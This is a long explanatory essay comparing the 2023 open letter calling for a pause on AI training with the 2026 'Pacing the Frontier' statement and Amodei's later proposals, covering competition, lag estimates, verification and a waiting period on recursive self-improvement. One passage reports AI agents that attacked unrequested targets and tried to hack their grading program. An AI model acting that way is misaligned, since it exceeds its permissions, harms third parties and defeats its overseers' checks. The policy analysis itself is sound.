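# The 2023 AI pause letter, the 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement, and the argument over competition

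## The two open letters and the terms they use

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks "all AI labs" to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The two documents came out more than three years apart, from different people, and only the 2023 letter asks for an immediate pause.

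The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies. It dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of it only when the Institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The heads of two AI developers, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed, as did a few DeepMind researchers, but the Institute's list of prominent signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

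The 2026 statement came from inside those companies. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also officially endorsed it. The statement's own page lists 1,171 names, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later quoted a count of 1,324. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

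The names invite one more confusion. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay of his own, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and there he did argue for slowing down now. The main dates are these:

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute issues *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, in which, as Scientific American reported, it argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.
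- 28 July 2026: employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his essay, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly respond in agreement the same day.
- 18 September 2026: four paying subscribers to AI services sue the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, as Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press.

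### The vocabulary

A training run is the long computation in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, the result of one such run by OpenAI.

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores about 158. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's 2025 range, scores 141. Because the 2023 limit of "more powerful than GPT-4" stays fixed as the frontier moves, a literal reading today would cover many cheap, everyday models.

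Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, but developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, so the Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some compute threshold. However, compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's total, yet it scores 148. A limit set at GPT-4's compute would therefore have allowed a model more capable than GPT-4.

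An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest open-weight model when it was announced in July 2026. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters on servers it controls and sells access. Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap a good deal, and people often use the two terms interchangeably, but Amazon publishes the weights of its Ergo model and Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models only as a service.

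A pause is a halt, for a stated time, to training models above a stated level. The 2023 letter, for example, called for a pause of at least six months on training models above the level of GPT-4. Pacing means deliberately keeping progress slower than competition would make it, without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) states that training would continue, but developers would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

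A six-month pause and a year of pacing at half speed (a figure chosen only for illustration) would forgo the same amount of progress, but better models would keep arriving throughout the year of pacing. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, either approach would forgo about 7 points, which is close to the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The current rate may well be higher. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

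His explanation for the speed-up is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds better AI systems. As an example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase. It also describes a recurring test in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People at the company still chose most of the problems.

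The term has a strict sense and a loose one. In June Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote "We are not there yet". In September Amodei applied it to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The loose sense is the useful one for questions about competition, because a company can pull away from its rivals well before AI can do all of its researchers' work.

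A leader is a developer at the frontier, a follower is a developer working behind it, and the lag is the time the follower needs to match what the leader can already do. Nobody can observe the lag in advance, so analysts estimate it by counting the days since a leader first reached the follower's current best score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

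Lag rises between a follower's releases and drops at each one. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. Raschka counts only publicly available models and points out that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the real lag longer. Lag predicts the time needed to catch up only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did then.

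### The market in 2023 and in late 2026

In the spring of 2023, few companies led AI development. TIME wrote that OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic were widely seen as the three most cutting-edge labs. It was reporting on a third document, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, which the heads of all three companies signed. The Future of Life Institute likewise wrote of "a very small pool of actors" able to train beyond GPT-4. Open-weight developers were well behind. Meta had offered its LLaMA models to researchers that February, and someone leaked the weights soon afterwards, but the models were much less capable than GPT-4. In China, Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot the same week GPT-4 came out.

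By late 2026 far more companies are building strong models, but *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three also led in 2023, and no pause has happened since, so their continued lead is not evidence that slowdowns keep leaders in front. Behind them in the United States are Musk's xAI (the SpaceXAI of the lawsuit), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

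Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models in China, rather than an equivalent trio. They range from specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released a model, LongCat 2.0, in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these models are open-weight.

How far behind these followers are depends heavily on the yardstick:

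| Source | Who trails the frontier | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, open or closed | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

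The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Chinese figure comes from a separate Epoch AI comparison, in which every frontier model since 2023 was American. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese gap at up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect.

The leading companies look much closer in ratings by ordinary users. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers, Stanford HAI (2026) recorded ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek in March 2026. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. That edge is small for a company said to be months ahead, probably because the everyday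 questions people ask there do not stretch either model. The cyber figure is likely more relevant to the safety argument.

### Two claims about competition

The catch-up argument is that if the leading developers slow down, those behind them will keep working and narrow the gap. A slowdown would then give the lead to less careful developers, or to China, without making anyone safer.

The entrenchment argument is that slowing frontier AI development, or the rules that slow it, protects the leading companies from challengers. Companies that already have the best models and the most customers would keep their lead, and newcomers would be unable to catch up.

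Neither view is fringe. The economist Christian Catalini asked of the 2026 statement, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" (quoted in The Next Web). On the other side, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving his personal opinion. The Trump administration criticized the companies' request more bluntly, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

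The effect of "a slowdown" on competition depends on what the term means. The examples here assume that a follower is 93 days behind a leader and moves as fast as the leader did over the same stretch. If only the leader stops for six months, the follower catches up after 93 days and is ahead for the remaining three months, as the catch-up argument predicts. If everyone must halt training runs above the leader's present level, the follower catches up and then has to stop too. If everyone drops to half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs 186 days to cover it, so the leader's advantage in time doubles, which is much closer to entrenchment.

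This leaves out the cost of complying with rules, which may burden a small company more than a large one. It also assumes that followers make their own progress. If much of their progress comes from learning from the leaders' released models, they will slow down when the leaders do, even if no one asks them to.

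## What the 2023 letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's letter, called for the six-month pause to start immediately, be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it called for governments to "institute a moratorium".

Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quotes a draft of the Institute's letter that included GPT-5 in the requested pause and described it as already in training. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was not training GPT-5. The final version omits the phrase and names no training run that an immediate pause would stop.

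The six months were a minimum, and the Future of Life Institute was not consistent about what would end the pause. The letter called on labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Three weeks later, the Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described a pause that would last until the labs had such protocols in place. That could have taken years. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, wrote six months later that nobody had found a way to guarantee that language models would behave ethically. An open-ended pause would affect competition very differently from a six-month one.

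To justify the timing, the Institute cited OpenAI, which had written in February that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute". The Institute answered, "That point is now." But OpenAI had described something closer to pacing than to a pause, because compute would have kept growing.

The letter also asked developers to help policymakers create new institutions and rules during the pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that this would take longer than six months.

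Almost everything except training new frontier models could continue. The Institute did not ask anyone to withdraw a product, and it wanted researchers to work on making existing models more accurate and easier to interpret. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4, connecting it to other services and adding customers.

### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

The Institute did not define what made a system more powerful than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear which systems counted. In its FAQ, the Institute referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and suggested a compute threshold without giving a number.

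A lab that wanted to comply would have needed to know, before starting a run, whether the result would be more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a good idea of how far anyone could predict this at the time. OpenAI's researchers wanted to forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted this curve to the results:

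$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is training compute, *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the small runs. They accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a standard programming test. These forecasts were good except for the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

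Other companies could not have turned this into a shared limit, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code and the curve applies only to models trained the same way. Some abilities were also hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A limit on compute was more workable, but OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's figure, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety, so only OpenAI knew exactly where a limit set at GPT-4's compute would lie. Its rivals would have had to rely on an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and labels that figure low-precision. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often works backward from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. It puts GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, at 2.2 × 10²⁵,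 too close to its GPT-4 estimate for any outsider to say with confidence which side of the limit that model falls on.

In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that "We'll make them better in other ways" (Musto, 2023, *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*). He was half right, because training runs kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. But developers also found other ways to improve models, which is how a model like Kimi K2.5 could beat GPT-4 with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute.

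### Checking that anyone had stopped

The Institute wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain who would verify it or how. Kahn (2023) pointed this out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke.

A detailed design did appear that same month, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The specialized chips used for training would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. Weights that matched no recorded run would point to a hidden one. The countries that make the chips would track where they went, to stop a developer from hiding some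 of them.

Nobody could have run this system in the spring of 2023. Shavit presented it as a set of open problems, and noted that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his proposal required. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Institute cited his proposal and asked for chips that could alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that the largest data centers are visible from orbit: "You can detect it from space". Satellite images could help an inspector find a data center, but they cannot show the size of a model being trained inside it.

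A government could have demanded records from companies in its territory, with penalties for lying, much as regulators do with financial transactions. That would probably have been the quickest route in the United States, but the government would have needed legal powers over AI training, and Tegmark said in the same interview that the country had no AI regulation. Without such powers, compliance would have depended mainly on trusting the companies and on the chance that an employee would reveal a violation.

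The technical work on verification is still unfinished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes verification research as "nascent" but considers it feasible to track chips and verify their use. Limits on research itself are harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use.

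### Who would have had to stop

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next closest model, DeepMind's Minerva, or about eight times as much. If the pause was measured by compute, every developer except OpenAI could therefore have multiplied its largest known training run by about eight without breaking it. They would have had to stop on reaching GPT-4's level if the pause was measured by capability instead.

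OpenAI was the only company already at the limit, but it had no immediate plans to exceed it. Altman told the US Senate in May that OpenAI did not plan to train GPT-5 within the next six months, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Google was developing Gemini and expected to have it ready later that year. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice GPT-4's total. If everyone had complied, the pause would probably have delayed Google more than OpenAI and kept OpenAI ahead for longer.

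A limit at GPT-4's level would have left smaller developers the most room to grow. It would not have stopped Llama 2, the open-weight model Meta released that summer, because Llama 2 does not appear on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations. Tegmark wanted governments to deal with open-weight models separately, though the letter contains no such request. He told The Guardian (2023), "Dangerous technology should not be open source."

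### What the Institute wrote about competition

The letter immediately drew the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) carried a warning from the Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, that a US pause would allow "China to gain an advantage". In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody would win by building a system that might be uncontrollable.

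It did not estimate how far behind anyone was. GPT-4's large advantage in compute makes the claim fairly plausible for early 2023. The claim is weaker as a general rule, because Chinese models have since trailed the frontier by 4 to 14 months, and six months would have been enough to close the shortest of those gaps. It also does not apply to a pause that continues until labs can show that their systems are safe.

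Tegmark went further when Albergotti asked him about China that September. He called the problem "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He argued that China's government had cracked down harder on its own technology companies than America's had, because the Communist Party is terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He concluded that each government could restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and that talks between governments would follow. Even if he is right about the party's motives, it might not accept a limit set at the level of an American model.

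The Institute wrote in the FAQ that the labs would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. *Policymaking in the Pause* likewise blames competition for rewarding "aggressive development at the expense of caution". The paper also warns that AI could concentrate "enormous power" in a few unelected corporations.

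Yet the Institute does not consider in the paper whether its own proposals might add to that concentration. It recommends that independent auditors certify high-risk systems before release, that developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of compute, and that anyone who develops a general-purpose system be strictly liable for the harm it causes, meaning liable even if they were not careless. It does not discuss what these duties would cost small companies, and the liability rule does not exempt them. It does say that training the most powerful systems will probably remain too expensive for "all but the best-resourced players", but only to argue that so few developers are easy to monitor.

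The paper says even less about China. It mentions that companies in countries under US export controls had evaded the controls by renting chips from cloud providers, and it recommends that providers check who their customers are. It does not treat China as a rival that a pause might help. Critics were quicker to raise concerns about domestic competition. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive", and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

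### Who signed, and how many

The counts do not rise steadily over time. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) gave a higher total on 31 March than the Institute gave five weeks later. *Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), gives the largest figure. The last count in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

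| Date in 2023 | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | More than 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March | Over 30,000 | Akhil |
| Mid-April | Over 20,000 | Future of Life Institute, policy paper |
| 5 May | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute, copy of the letter |
| Within two months of the letter | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| 21 September | More than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute, press release |

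Some of the early names were false. The letter had spread on social media before its planned release, and the Institute said in its FAQ that people had maliciously added others' names. The higher totals may include names that nobody had checked yet, but that is a guess.

Several signatories had their own AI companies. Besides Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, they included Andrew Critch, the chief executive of Encultured AI, and Elon Musk, whose xAI now competes with the leading AI companies. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, although Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Institute. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, but the published list of leading names includes nobody from a large Chinese AI company.

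The Institute confirmed to Narayan, Hu and colleagues that Altman did not sign the letter (*Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*). Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Two months later, Altman and many of the other leading figures who had not signed the letter signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not ask any company to stop anything. Fortune (2023) printed the statement in full.

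Signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting a pause. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most of those interviewed wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign, but it comes from the experts whose names gave the letter its early credibility.

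### What happened next

No leading lab announced a pause. An interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he could not email his engineers and tell them to stop. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" According to Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, he saw no effective way to pause without governments.

Altman responded to the letter on 13 April at an MIT event. Fox News reported that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it. But he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), he added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues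 the letter had left out. For example, OpenAI had just introduced plugins, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf.

The criticism was fair, because the limit applied only to training. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which could carry on with the plugins either way. For a few months OpenAI did not train GPT-5, which was roughly what the Institute had asked for, but it made no commitment to the other labs and gave nobody a way to check that it wasn't training the model.

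By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought competition had intensified. Governments had begun to pay attention, with hearings in the US Senate and plans for an international summit in Britain. But in September, Marcus complained that no new laws had passed.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and by that standard he considered the letter a success. He said that no company could pause alone, and told The Guardian that many of the executives had privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other".

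This is a secondhand account of private conversations, and Tegmark named no one. Pichai's public answer fits it well, but Altman's does not, because he objected to where the Institute had drawn the line and did not blame his rivals. Tegmark also described a less sympathetic motive to Albergotti. He said many of the people racing ahead expect the technology to give them enough power to stop everyone behind them. A promise by every lab to pause would reassure an executive who wants to stop but is afraid of losing ground, though it would appeal much less to one who expects to win.

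## What Pacing the Frontier and the 2026 proposals ask for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, also blames competition, saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had tried to get around this pressure by asking every lab to stop at once. *Pacing the Frontier* instead asks the US government to help build the means of slowing down, for possible later use. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had gone much further, proposing a waiting period and a government power to block training runs.

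### The July statement, clause by clause

The statement runs to about 150 words. The signatories write that AI could help create a much better future, but that nobody can guarantee one. They note that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories do not forecast how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

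In 2023 the Institute set its limit at GPT-4's level of capability. The employees worry about the rate of progress and about recursive self-improvement, the thing most likely to speed it up suddenly. Unlike the GPT-4 limit, their concern will not go out of date as models improve, but it is hard to say when recursive self-improvement has begun. It already has in the loose sense of the term, though not in the strict sense, and the signatories offer no test for it.

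Pacing the Frontier also says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. People can sign that whether they want a slowdown immediately or expect never to need one. The personal comments under the statement reflect this range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more measured. He signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary, and he wants labs to start designing the mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

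The signatories name two obstacles, competitive pressure and a lack of "technical and governance tools". These are separate problems, because companies that all wanted to slow down might still fail if they couldn't check on each other, and even perfect monitoring would not persuade a company that preferred to race. The request deals only with the tools, which the signatories do not describe beyond mentioning existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They presumably have in mind tools like Shavit's chip inspections and the methods on Scher's list.

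Pacing the Frontier asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The government would not have to lead this effort or use the results. The statement names no other country, sets no budget, deadline or threshold, and does not commit the signatories' employers to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore endorse it and keep training at full speed without contradicting it.

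### Who signed it

The organizers list signatories' names and job titles but don't give totals for each company or the share of its staff who signed. The first twenty names give a rough idea of where the support came from. Eight work at Anthropic, four at Google (including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer), three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. Four are from OpenAI, counting Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation.

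These prominent signatories may not reflect the other 1,151, but none of the twenty works at xAI or at a Chinese company. The best-known support came mostly from the leading companies, which would have to slow down, with hardly any from the trailing companies that might gain from a slowdown.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei used the employees' phrase as the title of an essay arguing that companies should start pacing now. His two reasons were the recent acceleration in AI progress and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

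The incident did little damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a large extrapolation from one event, though he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

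He wrote that the idea of a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers something to study, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

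He has a point about alignment research. But the Institute also wanted the time to set up regulators and develop ways to track computing power, which did not have to wait for stronger models. Three years later, the July signatories were still asking for such tools.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's.
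- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

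This improves on 2023, when the Institute could not say who would verify a pause. An evaluator inside the company can look at a training run directly, without special chips. But evaluators see only the companies that let them in. They could confirm that Anthropic had slowed down, but they could not tell Anthropic whether a developer without evaluators had done so.

Coordination among companies is harder. Amodei said some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and needed government support. The companies want an antitrust waiver for this, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed that request as a ruse. On global coordination, Amodei wanted the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

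### The response in September

The heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), xAI (Elon Musk) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) had all publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) by Michael Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs and writes a newsletter about the AI industry. Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips many AI companies train on.

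This was consistent for Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter. Altman's position had changed more. He had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, but he backed a rival's plan within hours. Still, agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than doing it, and only Anthropic had committed to a specific step.

The Trump administration rejected the idea. After the executives had said yes, "Washington called it a hoax," as Parekh (2026) recalled in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This was a serious problem for the plan because Amodei was relying on government to make coordination legal and to bind companies that had not volunteered.

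Some critics who wanted more regulation were unhappy too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to trusting the head of the company that was then winning the race and preparing to go public. The September plan would have given companies a large say in setting the pace. Amodei partly answered this objection in his next essay.

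### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out an early outline for legislation. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

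The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents. That goes beyond rules that apply only when a company releases a product. Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that theft and misbehavior are just as much a danger with models a company keeps for its own use. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The government could then block a release or even a training run. Amodei wanted these decisions to follow a defined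 administrative process so that they would not be arbitrary or secretive. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

#### The speed limit

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which AI improves itself without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks no company should do this, and his proposal is meant to draw a line somewhere before it.

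The proposed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

A 90-day wait would not cost 90 days of progress, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If nothing else changes, a wait of *W* days then sets the company back by this many days:

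$$D = W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

A 90-day wait sets a company back 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster (*s* = 1.2), and 45 days if it makes research twice as fast. The rule hardly affects a company whose models contribute little to its research, and its effect grows as self-improvement speeds up. It therefore targets the danger the July signatories described much better than a general pause would.

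It also depends heavily on what "significantly" means. A developer could improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as significant. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed earlier one, if it could measure capability well enough.

#### Pacing the frontier

In September Amodei had suggested two ways to slow the whole frontier. One was to limit the compute that companies use for capabilities research. The other was to set capability thresholds and block any model that reached one without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer. They would also cover a model such as Kimi K2.5, which a compute limit could miss.

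Parekh argued that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to a license to train, and called this the essay's most far-reaching idea. That seems right, because a company at a threshold would have to hold back its next model until it satisfied the agency. For that company, this would be a legally enforced version of the open-ended pause that the Future of Life Institute described in its 2023 policy paper. Amodei rejects a pause for the whole industry, but the agency he proposes could impose one on any company whose safeguards had fallen behind.

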